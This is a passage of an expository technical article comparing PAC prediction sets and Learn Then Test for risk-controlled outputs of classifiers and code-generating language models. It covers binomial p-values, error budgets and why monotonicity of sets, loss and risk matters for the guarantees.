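# PAC prediction sets versus Learn Then Test for generated outputs, and why monotonicity matters

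## What a risk-control guarantee promises

PAC ("probably approximately correct") prediction sets and Learn Then Test are two statistical procedures for limiting how often a machine-learning model's output is wrong. Both leave the model unchanged and use a sample of labelled examples to choose how cautious to make the rule that turns its raw output into what a user sees. Neither requires knowledge of how the model works or how the data are distributed. Of the two, only PAC prediction sets require errors to fall steadily as the output becomes more cautious. Researchers first applied both procedures to tasks such as labelling images, and have since applied them to language models that write code and text.

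Suppose a programmer wants a code-generation tool to give a correct program at least 90% of the time, but the language model behind it is correct less often than that. The tool can instead return a *prediction set*, a set of candidate programs, and aim for the set to contain a correct program for at least 90% of requests. *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) does this with Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The user sees a partial program with holes where the model's output is uncertain, and the set consists of every program that can be made by filling the holes. Returning all possible programs would also meet the 90% target but would be useless, so the sets should be as small as the target allows.

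The size of the sets depends on a *setting* λ. In the simplest case, λ is a threshold on the score that the model gives each candidate, and the set contains every candidate that scores at least λ. Raising λ makes the sets smaller, so low thresholds are safe settings and high thresholds are bold ones. To pick a threshold, the developer needs a *calibration set* of n requests that have known correct answers and were not in the model's training data. The *loss* measures the error on one request. Here it is 1 if the set contains no correct program and 0 otherwise, though other tasks use graded losses, such as the share of objects in a photograph that the output missed. The *risk* R(λ) is the average loss over the population of requests, which in this example is the fraction of requests whose sets contain no correct program. The developer wants R(λ) to be at most α = 10%. Nobody can observe R(λ),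 so the developer has to estimate it from the calibration set, and the estimate can be too low by chance.

### Two probabilities

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, write the goal as

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where λ̂ is the setting that the procedure picks from the calibration data. The user chooses α and δ in advance. PAC prediction sets aim at the same inequality, with the miss rate as the risk.

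This line contains two probabilities, one of which is inside R. If the threshold is fixed at, say, λ = 0.3 and the tool runs on new requests forever, R(0.3) is the share of requests on which it misses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains that R(0.3) is a fixed but unknown number. The only randomness is in which request comes next.

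The outer probability, P, is taken over the calibration sets a developer could have collected. If 1,000 developers with the same model each gathered their own n requests and ran the same procedure, they would get different values of λ̂ and therefore different risks. If δ is 10%, on average at most 100 of them would get a setting whose risk exceeds α. The rest would have a tool that misses at most 10% of requests, as long as requests keep coming from the same population. Only an unlucky calibration set can make the risk exceed α, but a developer cannot tell from the data whether theirs was unlucky, and the guarantee does not limit how high the risk goes in those cases. It also does not give a probability for any particular program. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) traces this type of guarantee to work on "tolerance limits" by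 the statisticians Wilks and Wald in the early 1940s.

Standard conformal prediction, a closely related and better-known method, guarantees only that the expected value of R(λ̂) over calibration sets is at most α. Conformal risk control extends this guarantee to other losses. Bian and Barber describe the worst case it allows. With α at 10%, one calibration set in ten could lead to prediction sets that never contain the right answer, as long as the other nine lead to sets that always do. The usual "split" version of conformal prediction, which calibrates on examples held out from training, behaves much better. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the true coverage typically lands between 88% and 92%. Still, about half of all developers would get coverage below 90%. Running split conformal prediction at a stricter error level turns the average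 guarantee into a PAC guarantee. A level of α − √(log(1/δ)/2n) is sufficient, according to a bound that Bian and Barber take from Vovk. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, this means aiming for 6.6% errors instead of 10%. A PAC guarantee also doesn't imply the average one at the same α. If α and δ are both 10% and the risk is 100% in the unlucky cases, the average risk can reach 19%.

### From an error count to a p-value

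Suppose the developer has 100 calibration requests and is considering one setting, chosen before looking at the data. If they accept it whenever it makes ten errors or fewer, a setting whose true risk is just above the 10% limit will pass about 58% of the time.

The binomial distribution gives the exact limit. Each request either produces an error or doesn't, and the requests are independent, so the number of errors behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. With a true error rate of 10%, the probability of five or fewer errors is 0.058, and the probability of six or fewer is 0.117. A developer with δ = 10% can therefore accept a setting with five errors, but not one with six. With δ = 5%, the limit drops to four errors (probability 0.024).

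These probabilities are *p-values*. In general, if a setting makes k errors on n calibration examples, its binomial p-value is

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k),

the probability of k or fewer errors if the true rate were exactly α. What makes a number computed from the calibration set a valid p-value is this: when the setting's true risk exceeds α, the number is at most u with probability at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. Accepting a setting only when p ≤ δ then lets a bad setting through with probability at most δ. It does not follow that a setting with p = 0.058 has a 5.8% chance of being bad. The p-value describes how often a bad setting would look this good.

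Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) prove in *Conformal Language Modeling* that the binomial p-value is valid. When the true error rate α′ is above α, low error counts are less likely, so for every k the probability of k or fewer errors is no larger under α′ than under α. The developer doesn't know α′ and computes the p-value with α, which gives a value at least as large as α′ would. By the definition of a cumulative distribution, the value computed with α′ is at most u with probability at most u, so the same holds for the value computed with α. This is also why a true rate just above 10% is the hardest case. At a true rate of 15%, five or fewer errors in 100 occur only about 0.16% of the time.

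Good settings can also fail the test. A setting with a true risk of 5%, half the limit, makes five or fewer errors in 100 examples, and so passes, only 62% of the time. A larger calibration set helps. With α and δ both at 10%, even a setting that makes no errors needs at least 22 examples to pass.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the same binomial probability by e, about 2.72. This factor appears in a bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues use for losses anywhere between 0 and 1, but a proof by Quach and colleagues shows that it is unnecessary when the loss can only be 0 or 1. The factor keeps the p-value valid but makes the test stricter. In the example above, it would cut the permitted errors from five to four.

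The guarantee so far applies to one setting, fixed in advance. If a developer tests fifty settings and keeps the least conservative one that passes, each test is another chance for an unsafe setting to pass by luck. PAC prediction sets handle this with a threshold rule that relies on errors changing monotonically with the threshold, while Learn Then Test corrects for multiple testing.

### When the output is generated

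An image classifier can score each of its 1,000 classes, but a code generator cannot score every possible program, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. Khakhar and colleagues point out that even a set with a small fraction of all programs may be exponentially large. The set therefore needs a compact form, such as a program with holes, or must come from sampling, where the model writes several answers and the tool keeps some of them. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) deals with a problem specific to sampling, which is that sometimes none of the samples is acceptable. No threshold can then produce a set that contains an acceptable answer. If this happens on more than a share α of requests, no setting meets the target, and the procedure should certify nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues' procedure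 includes this option.

Generation tasks also tend to have more than one right answer. There are many ways to write a function that sorts a list, but a loss that compares the set with a single reference program counts a different working program as an error. Xu and colleagues, like Quach and colleagues, instead count an error only when the set contains no acceptable output.

A person or a program then has to decide which outputs are acceptable. Xu and colleagues run test cases. For chest X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues use a second model to extract 14 labels from the generated report, and accept the report if all of them match the labels from a radiologist's report. For trivia questions, they require an exact match with a reference answer after minor clean-up. They suggest that real users would be the most reliable judges, but expensive.

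The guarantee covers the check's verdicts, which can differ from true correctness. Quach and colleagues prove that the bound carries over to true correctness if the check is strict enough that everything it accepts is correct, though the sets are then larger than necessary. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) objects to the whole approach because a lenient check may let through incomplete or misleading answers. Suppose that on 3% of requests, the only program in the set that passes the tests is faulty. The true miss rate could then be 13%, while the 10% guarantee still formally holds.

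### What "distribution-free" still assumes

A "distribution-free" guarantee holds for any distribution of the data, but calibration inputs and future inputs must be independent draws from the same one. Quach and colleagues note that this excludes conversations with several turns, where each prompt depends on the ones before. It also excludes any change in the distribution between calibration and use. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a diagnostic system calibrated on scans split evenly between infants and adults, then used on patients who are 95% adults. The same problem arises when a developer calibrates a code generator on textbook exercises and then releases it inside a company's codebase. The assumption that the distribution stays the same may well be the one most likely to fail for a deployed tool, since people change what they ask for once they learn what it can do. *PAC Prediction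 Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) extends PAC prediction sets to the case where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not, using weights for how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

Even when the assumption holds, R is an average over all inputs, so it can be low while the risk for some group of inputs is high. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which group A makes up 90% and group B 10%. Prediction sets that always contain the right answer for A and never for B have exactly 90% coverage. Similarly, a code generator could fail on every database query and still meet its target if only one request in ten is a database query.

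Milder versions of this occur in real data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports subgroup figures for prediction sets with a 90% average guarantee. Coverage was about 94% for women and 86% for men. It was 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and 82% for those aged 60 and over, so the people at highest risk of heart disease had the least reliable predictions. Those sets used conformal prediction, but a PAC guarantee has the same gap, because δ limits the chance that an unrepresentative calibration sample breaks the guarantee, not how unevenly errors fall across inputs. For language models, Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, argue that a single threshold for all prompts tends to cover hard prompts too rarely and easy ones more often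 than necessary.

Earlier results cited by Bian and Barber show that, when inputs vary continuously, no method can give a guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions. A developer who can name the important groups in advance can calibrate each one separately. In the cardiovascular study, this brought every group to 90%, but the system then passed 71% of cases in the oldest group to a clinician, up from 59%. Separate calibration also needs enough examples from each group. If only 10 of 100 calibration requests are database queries, the p-value for that group is 0.35 even if the system makes no errors on them.

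## How PAC prediction sets choose a threshold

The binomial p-value tests one threshold, which the developer has to fix before looking at the calibration data. With PAC prediction sets, the developer instead uses the same formula to work out how many calibration errors are acceptable, and the data then determine the threshold. The idea comes from a problem about factory parts.

### Tolerance regions

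A *tolerance region* is a range, computed from a sample, that contains at least a chosen share of the whole population with a chosen probability. Wilks developed the idea after Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of industrial quality control, asked for a way to give guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts, from which a manufacturer can usually test only a sample. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* describes Wilks's equation for the sample size at which the range between the smallest and largest measurements is a tolerance region.

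The one-sided version is easy to check by hand. Suppose an engineer measures the strength of 22 parts drawn at random from a lot. With probability at least 90%, at least 90% of the lot is as strong as the weakest of the 22, or stronger. This claim can fail only if none of the 22 comes from the weakest tenth of the lot, and the probability of that is 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. The calculation assumes random sampling but nothing about how strength varies across the lot.

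The score that a model gives to the correct answer takes the place of strength here. If a developer sets the threshold to the lowest such score among 22 calibration examples, then with probability at least 90%, the resulting sets contain the correct answer for at least 90% of future inputs.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a guarantee of this kind for split conformal prediction and showed how it follows from classical results on tolerance regions. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, restated it in terms of learning theory, where "PAC" comes from, and added an explicit algorithm for neural networks. They note that their main theorem is equivalent to Vovk's, so their contribution is mostly the algorithm and the choice of scores.

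### The algorithm

Take an image classifier that gives each of 1,000 labels a score between 0 and 1. The developer has n calibration images with known labels and has chosen α and δ.

1. Find the error budget k, the largest whole number for which P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) < δ. It depends only on n, α and δ, so the developer can compute it before running the model.
2. Run the model on each calibration image and record the score of the true label.
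3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold λ̂ to the (k+1)-th.
4. For a new image, score every label and return all those that score at least λ̂.

At the threshold λ̂, at most k true labels in the calibration set score too low to be included in their prediction sets. Any higher threshold would also exclude the true label with the (k+1)-th lowest score, so λ̂ is the highest threshold that excludes at most k.

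With 100 calibration images and α = δ = 10%, k is 5. If the six lowest true-label scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.11, the threshold is 0.11. A new photograph might get 0.62 for "wolf", 0.21 for "husky", 0.12 for "coyote" and less than 0.05 for everything else, which gives a set of three labels. A clearer photograph that gets 0.97 for "wolf" would get a set of one label. Calibration uses only the scores of the true labels, so the scores of wrong labels affect the size of the sets but not how often they omit the true label.

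Errors can only increase as the threshold rises, so the developer needs only one test at level δ, even though they have in effect compared every possible threshold on the same data.

The guarantee holds for any scores, but bad scores make the sets large. All inputs share one threshold, so keeping the sets small requires scores that are comparable between inputs and rank the labels sensibly for each one. In an example from Park and colleagues, a model gives three labels scores of 1/3 each for one image, and 3/4, 1/4 and 0 for another. Any threshold low enough to keep the second label for the second image also keeps all three labels for the first.

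For this reason they begin with *temperature scaling*, which uses a single extra parameter to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. They fit this parameter on separate data so that the scores do not depend on the calibration set. In tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, temperature scaling made the sets smaller for the AlexNet model but larger for GoogLeNet. It is probably best to treat this step as optional but worth trying.

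### The error budget

The table below shows how the budget grows as the calibration set gets larger, for α = δ = 10%. The last column gives the true miss rate of the chosen threshold, averaged over possible calibration sets.

| Calibration examples (n) | Errors allowed (k) | Error rate allowed | Average true miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | no threshold allowed | – | – |
| 22 | 0 | 0% | 4.3% |
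| 38 | 1 | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 87 | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 961 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The minimum is 22 examples, as for a single test, because 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.109 is above δ. In general, the first threshold becomes available when (1 − α)ⁿ < δ, or roughly when n exceeds log(1/δ)/α.

The permitted error rate rises from 5% at n = 100 to 8.7% at n = 1,000 because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the true rate. If a threshold misses exactly 10% of the time, the observed error rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in samples of 100 and just under 1 point in samples of 1,000. To keep the chance of a misleadingly low count below 10%, k must be about 1.3 standard deviations below the expected count, a margin of nearly 4 points for 100 examples and 1.2 points for 1,000. Rounding also lowers the permitted rate more in the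 smaller sample, since six errors in 100 narrowly fails the binomial test and the limit has to drop to five. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

The average miss rate in the last column is (k + 1)/(n + 1). This is because the n sorted scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, k + 1 of which lie below the threshold, and the true-label score of a new image is equally likely to fall into any gap. With 100 examples, the developer asked for a miss rate of at most 10% and gets 5.9% on average, but the sets are larger than they would need to be with a bigger calibration sample.

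This formula assumes that scores vary continuously, so ties have probability zero. Vovk shows that, under the same assumption, the binomial condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The chance that calibration picks a threshold with a miss rate above α is then exactly the binomial probability, about 5.8% for n = 100 and 9% for n = 1,000. The guarantee still holds if scores tie.

Vovk's result also improves on the conversion from conformal prediction given earlier, in which a developer with 1,000 examples targets a 6.6% error rate to get a PAC guarantee at 10%. The 6.6% comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a simple general bound that is rather loose here. With the exact binomial formula, the developer can run split conformal prediction at 8.8%, which gives the same threshold as a budget of 87 errors.

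General-purpose bounds from learning theory need far more examples than the binomial rule. One standard bound uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of rules is, and holds for all thresholds at once. For α = δ = 10%, Park and colleagues' version of this bound would need about 1,250 examples before it allowed any threshold, while the binomial rule needs 22. Their main ImageNet experiment set α to 1% and δ to 0.001%. With 20,000 calibration images, the VC bound still allowed no threshold, while the binomial rule allowed an error rate of roughly 0.7% on those images. At the same settings, the prediction sets for AlexNet and GoogLeNet missed the true label on 0.66% and 0.61% of test images.

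### From error counts to confidence bounds

Evaluating a finished classifier on test data is very similar: a developer counts the errors and converts the count into an upper limit on the true error rate. Vovk points out that the formulas are almost the same, except that here the developer chooses the number of errors (approximately) in advance instead of observing it.

In their work on covariate shift, Park and colleagues restate the threshold rule in the form of an ordinary test. For each threshold they compute the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard upper confidence limit for a binomial rate, and they take the highest threshold whose bound is at most α. Five errors in 100 give a 90% upper bound of 9.1%, and six give 10.3%, so the most errors allowed is again five. This form makes it easier to see how to extend the method to other kinds of loss, because they have upper confidence bounds too.

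*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to *risk-controlling prediction sets*, which have the same PAC guarantee but allow the risk to be the average of any monotone loss. The extension also needs nested sets and a safest setting whose risk is zero.

Bates and colleagues give the example of a brain-scan classifier where missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and missing a normal result has a loss of 0.1. With losses this unequal, it makes sense to threshold probability times loss instead of probability alone, so that a 1% chance of stroke counts for more than a 60% chance of a normal scan. They prove that if the probabilities were exactly right, no other sets with the same or lower risk would be smaller on average.

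Another example uses a tree of categories. When the classifier is unsure of a dog's breed, it can answer "dog" or "animal" instead. The loss is the number of steps from the answer to the nearest category that contains the true label, divided by the depth of the tree, so the loss is smaller when the answer is nearly right. A further example uses photographs with several correct labels, where the loss is the share of those labels that the set misses.

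The procedure has two parts. For each setting λ, the developer computes an upper confidence bound R̂⁺(λ) from the calibration data, with the property that

P(R(λ) ≤ R̂⁺(λ)) ≥ 1 − δ.

This bound is *pointwise*: it holds with probability 1 − δ for each setting taken alone, and there is no promise that the bounds for all settings hold together. The developer then starts from the safest setting, moves towards bolder ones, and stops as soon as a bound reaches α. The chosen setting is the boldest one for which

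R̂⁺(λ′) < α for every λ′ ≤ λ.

(Bates and colleagues number their settings in the opposite direction, with larger λ for larger sets, so their version of the formula looks reversed.)

A setting qualifies only if it and every safer setting pass. Suppose α is 10% and the bounds at λ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 are 3%, 6%, 10.4%, 9.8% and 13%. The procedure picks 0.2 because 0.3 fails, even though the bound at 0.4 is below 10%. For yes/no errors, requiring every safer setting to pass makes no difference, because a safer threshold never makes more errors on the same data and so never has a higher binomial bound. With graded losses it can matter, because some bounds depend on how much the losses vary as well as on their average, so they may fall and rise again as λ increases.

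### Which bound to use

The choice of bound affects the size of the sets but not the validity of the guarantee. Bates and colleagues compare several bounds for losses between 0 and 1. (A developer can rescale other losses with a known maximum, such as the costs in the brain-scan example.)

The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

R̂⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + √(log(1/δ)/2n),

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set. For δ = 10% and n = 1,000 it adds 3.4 percentage points. For n = 100 it adds 10.7, so with α = 10% no setting can pass, even one with no loss at all. Bates and colleagues include this bound for illustration only.

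The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound combines two sharper inequalities. If the true risk is R, the probability of an average loss of t or less, for t below R, is at most the smaller of

exp(−n[t log(t/R) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − R))]) and e · P(Bin(n, R) ≤ ⌈nt⌉).

The first is a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality. The second is Bentkus's inequality, the source of the factor e mentioned earlier. The upper bound on the risk is the largest R for which the smaller of the two is at least δ. With 1,000 examples and α = δ = 10%, a setting can pass with an average loss of up to about 8.2%, compared with 6.6% under the simple Hoeffding bound. The exact binomial rule would allow 8.7%, but it applies only when every loss is 0 or 1.

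Neither of these bounds takes account of how much the losses vary. If every calibration example had a loss of exactly 5%, it would be strange to add several points for sampling error. The Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound adapts to the variation, and the easiest way to understand it is as a bet. For each candidate risk R, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that losses will be lower than R. After the j-th example, with loss Lⱼ, the gambler's money is multiplied by

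1 − νⱼ(Lⱼ − R),

where the stake νⱼ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier examples. The money grows when the loss is below R and shrinks when it is above. If the true risk is R, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. When δ is 10%, a tenfold gain is therefore good evidence that the true risk is below R. The upper bound is the lowest R at which the gambler makes such a gain at some point in the sequence.

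The stakes are larger when past losses have varied little, which makes the bound tighter for consistent losses. With 1,000 losses of exactly 5% and δ = 10%, the bound is about 5.2%, compared with 8.4% for the simple Hoeffding bound.

In simulations with a million repetitions per setting, Bates and colleagues found that this bound was the tightest for all the graded losses they tried, and about as good as Hoeffding–Bentkus for yes/no losses. They recommend it for any bounded loss with more than two values, and the exact binomial bound for yes/no losses. The normal approximation often gave bounds that were too low when the true risk was small and the sample was not large.

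If a loss has no upper limit, a rare and enormous value may not have appeared in the sample. Without further assumptions, any bound that is valid for all such losses must therefore be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. To avoid this, a developer has to cap the loss or assume a limit on how widely it varies relative to its average.

### How much calibration data is enough

The guarantee still holds with a small calibration set, but the prediction sets are larger than they need to be. As a rule of thumb, Bates and colleagues consider a calibration set large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk (a bound of 11% for a risk of 10%). Based on their simulations with bounded losses, they suggest around 1,000 examples for α = 0.1, a few thousand for α = 0.01, and about 10,000 for α = 0.001. A stricter δ requires relatively few additional examples, because the number needed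 grows only with log(1/δ).

These figures look too optimistic for yes/no errors. With α = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, a threshold with a true error rate of α makes ten errors on average, but the binomial budget is five. The permitted error rate is therefore 0.05%, half of α. Bringing it within 10% of α would take about 160,000 examples, compared with about 16,000 for α = 0.01 and 1,500 for α = 0.1. Graded losses can need far fewer examples because they may vary much less than a loss that is always 0 or 1. A developer with a yes/no loss can compute k directly instead of using a rule of thumb.

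Some applications have far less data than this. For a protein-structure task, Bates and colleagues had only 35 calibration proteins, and called the exact bounds "hopelessly conservative" at that size. They used the normal approximation instead, and it nearly kept the risk at the target. But the approximation is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples, so it gives up these methods' distinguishing feature, a guarantee that holds for the actual sample size.

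### When no threshold qualifies

With α = δ = 10% and 21 or fewer examples, no budget k exists. Park and colleagues treated such cases as having no solution and chose looser values of α and δ for their smallest datasets. The later paper on covariate shift instead sets the threshold to zero when no threshold qualifies. Scores are never negative, so every set then contains every label and cannot miss the correct one. The PAC guarantee therefore holds for a calibration set of any size, even an empty one. Risk-controlling prediction sets also ensure that a valid setting always exists, by requiring the safest setting to have zero risk.

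An experiment in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens when there are too few calibration examples. The paper is about adapting a classifier to new tasks from a few examples, and one baseline calibrates directly on the new task, with 20 labelled images from each of five classes. With α set to 10% and δ to 0.001%, the binomial rule needs at least 110 examples. The baseline has only 100, so it has to return all five labels for every image, however good the classifier is, and the sets satisfy the guarantee but carry no information. Ten more examples would allow a threshold, provided that it made no errors on any of the 110.

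The fallback also requires returning every possible answer, which a tool that only samples a few answers from a language model cannot do.

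## What monotonicity means and where the guarantee depends on it

In the last section, the developer compared every possible threshold on the same calibration data but needed only one test, because errors can only increase as the threshold rises. Papers on prediction sets call this monotonicity, but they also use the word for several related properties, and it matters which one they mean. When monotonicity fails, one common way of choosing a setting loses its guarantee, while another keeps it but tends to give larger sets.

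### Four properties with one name

1. *Nested sets*: for every input, the safer setting's set contains the bolder setting's set.
2. *Monotone loss*: whenever one set contains another, the larger set has the same loss or a lower one.
3. *Monotone risk*: the average loss over the population never falls as the setting becomes bolder.
4. *Ordered size*: the sets never grow as the setting becomes bolder.

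Whether the sets are nested depends on how the developer builds them, and whether the loss is monotone depends on how the developer scores them. The definition of a monotone loss does not involve λ. The risk depends on the sets, the loss and the population.

Nested sets have ordered sizes as long as the measure of size never ranks a set below one of its own subsets. If the loss is also monotone, then so is the risk, because the loss on each example cannot fall as the setting becomes bolder, and so the average cannot fall either. Bates and colleagues therefore list nesting and monotone loss as separate assumptions.

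Nesting implies ordered size, but there are no other implications among the four. In the table's counterexamples, every input is a photograph of a cat and there are only two settings. The "miss" loss is 1 if the set omits "cat" and 0 otherwise. The other loss, the false discovery proportion, is the share of labels in the set that are wrong.

| Safer set | Bolder set | Loss | Nested sets | Monotone loss | Monotone risk | Ordered size |
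| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat, dog | cat | share wrong | yes | no | no (½, then 0) | yes |
| dog, fox | cat | miss | no | yes | no (1, then 0) | yes |
| cat | dog, fox | miss | no | yes | yes (0, then 1) | no |
| cat | dog | share wrong | no | no | yes (0, then 1) | yes |

Sets built by thresholding a score are always nested, because a label that scores at least 0.4 also scores at least 0.3. Khakhar and colleagues prove a converse for partial programs, that any nested family is equivalent to thresholding some score, except possibly at finitely many values of λ. Sets built in other ways can easily fail to be nested.

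For example, the method of Xu and colleagues removes the fewest nodes of a program's syntax tree that will keep the total uncertainty of the remaining nodes at or below λ. Suppose the program is a function call with two arguments, and the method may make only one hole. The first argument is a single node with uncertainty 5. The second has two nodes with uncertainty 3 each, and the call itself has no uncertainty. At λ = 5, the method has to remove the second argument, which is two nodes. At λ = 6, it only has to remove the first, which is one node. The bolder setting, λ = 6, removes less code, as it should, but neither set of programs contains the other. If the model got only the first argument wrong, the safer setting keeps the mistake and the bolder one removes it. This is a more realistic version of the table's second row, where the size is ordered and the loss is monotone, but the error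 disappears as the setting becomes bolder.

Xu and colleagues use the word "monotonicity" for three of these properties. In their abstract, it is an assumption about risk that PAC prediction sets rely on. In their background section, it is mainly the nesting condition, from which they derive the order of the risk. In describing their own method, they use it to mean that the number of removed nodes falls as λ rises, a property they correctly call "distinct from and weaker than" nesting. The claim "PAC prediction sets need monotonicity" could therefore be true or false depending on which sense is meant.

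The loss itself can also fail to be monotone. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) calibrate systems that draw boxes around objects in photographs. Lowering the confidence threshold only adds boxes, but it can still increase the measured error because of how the output is scored. The developer first matches each real object to a predicted box, usually the nearest one by some measure that may combine position and class. Suppose one box surrounds a boat tightly but gives "boat" a probability of only 50%. A lower threshold lets in a second box that gives "boat" a much higher probability but cuts off the bow. If the match moves to the second box, the position error rises, although the first box is still in the output. Andéol and colleagues report that their losses were close to monotone in most experiments, but not exactly monotone.

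Finally, a monotone risk is a weaker property than a monotone loss, because risk is an average over examples. Suppose half of all photographs show cats and half show dogs. The safer setting always answers "cat" and the bolder one always answers "dog". Both have a risk of 50%, so the risk is monotone, since it never falls as the setting gets bolder. But in a calibration sample of 47 cats and 53 dogs, the safer setting makes 53 errors and the bolder one makes 47. This can't happen with nested sets and a monotone loss, because the bolder setting's loss is never lower than the safer one's on any example.

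### The proof for a monotone risk

Bates and colleagues choose the least conservative setting of λ for which the upper confidence bound R̂⁺ is below α both there and at every more conservative setting. Their proof assumes that the risk is monotone and continuous in λ. They suppose that the true risk at the chosen setting exceeds α, then work out what must have happened for that setting to be chosen.

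1. Let λ* be the boldest setting whose true risk is at most α. Nobody knows where λ* is, but it depends only on the model and the population, not on the calibration data. Since the risk is continuous, R(λ*) = α. (If even the boldest setting has acceptable risk, nothing can go wrong.)
2. Suppose calibration picks a bad setting, so R(λ̂) > α.
3. The risk never falls as λ rises, so every setting up to λ* has a risk of at most α. The bad setting must therefore be bolder: λ̂ > λ*.
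4. The rule could only get as far as λ̂ if the bound was below α at every safer setting. One of those is λ*, so R̂⁺(λ*) < α.
5. But the true risk at λ* is exactly α. The bound at λ* is therefore lower than the risk it is supposed to exceed, and by the definition of the bound this has probability at most δ.

So the probability of a bad choice is also at most δ. The developer may have computed bounds for thousands of settings, and many of them could be wrong at once on an unlucky calibration set. A pointwise bound is still enough, because the proof requires only the bound at λ* to be right.

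λ* does not depend on the calibration data, which matters because a pointwise bound is not guaranteed to hold for the setting that did best on the sample. That setting varies from sample to sample and tends to be one where the bound is too low.

Assuming continuity mostly just simplifies the argument. A finite grid may have no setting with a risk of exactly α, but the safest setting with a risk above α can replace λ*. The rule can return a bad setting only if it also accepts this one, which again means that the setting's bound is below its true risk.

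### The boldest setting that passes

The original algorithm of Park and colleagues uses a simpler rule. It takes the highest threshold that gives at most k errors on the calibration set, without checking the lower, safer ones.

The proof is nearly the same, with λ* as before, but step 4 needs a different justification. Suppose the chosen threshold λ̂, which has at most k calibration errors, is above λ*. Raising the threshold can only remove labels from a set, so any set that omits the true label at λ* also omits it at λ̂. Therefore λ* has at most k errors too. The number of errors at λ* follows a binomial distribution with rate α, and k is chosen small enough that the probability of at most k errors is below δ.

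This argument compares errors example by example, so the losses must be in order on each example, as they are with nested sets and a monotone loss. A monotone risk does not ensure this order.

The following example shows how badly the rule can do without that order. Take n = 100 and α = δ = 10%, so that a setting passes with five errors or fewer. Suppose there are ten settings, with true risks that rise in tiny steps from 10.001% to 10.010%. The risk is monotone, and all ten settings are (barely) bad. Each passes with a probability of about 5.8%. If their errors were independent, the probability that at least one passes would be

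1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰ ≈ 45%.

Whenever one passes, the rule returns a bad setting. The developer asked for a failure probability of at most 10% and got 45%. With 50 such settings, the probability would be about 95%.

With nested sets and a monotone loss, the error count never rises as the sets grow. If any of the ten settings passes, the safest of them also passes. The probability that any passes therefore equals the probability that the safest one does, which is 5.8% however many settings there are.

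Real settings usually fall in between, because the developer tests them all on the same calibration examples and most of them tend to fail on the same hard ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect p-values at nearby settings to be highly dependent. But even a little independence can undermine the guarantee. Suppose all ten settings fail on the same 8% of requests, and each also fails independently on about 2% of the rest, for a total of 10%. The probability that at least one passes is then about 16%.

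| Errors of the ten bad settings | Boldest setting that passes | Stop at the first failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In order (nested sets, monotone loss) | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Mostly shared | 16% | 5.8% |
| Independent | 45% | 5.8% |

The table gives the probability of returning a bad setting. The last column is for the rule in the next subsection.

Language models probably make the problem worse in one respect, because when a tool draws fresh samples from the model at each setting, even two identical settings will produce somewhat different errors. Developers generally can't reliably tell how dependent the errors are. In *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose speed settings for language models that generate several tokens at once, testing all the candidates on the same prompts. They describe the resulting dependence between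 p-values as uncontrolled, and use a correction for multiple tests that is valid under any dependence.

A developer can also replace each loss with a slightly higher one that is monotone by construction, as Andéol and colleagues do. The tightest replacement is the largest loss that the example has at the current setting or any more conservative one. The error counts are then monotone too, so the least conservative setting that passes is again a valid choice. However, the replacement overstates the loss at some settings, which leads to larger sets.

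### Stopping at the first failure

The alternative is to scan the settings one at a time. Before looking at the calibration data, the developer lists a finite number of settings, usually from safest to riskiest. They test each in turn at the full level δ, stop at the first one that fails, and return the last one that passed. If the first setting fails, they return nothing. Statisticians call this *fixed sequence testing*, and Angelopoulos and colleagues include it among the procedures for Learn Then Test.

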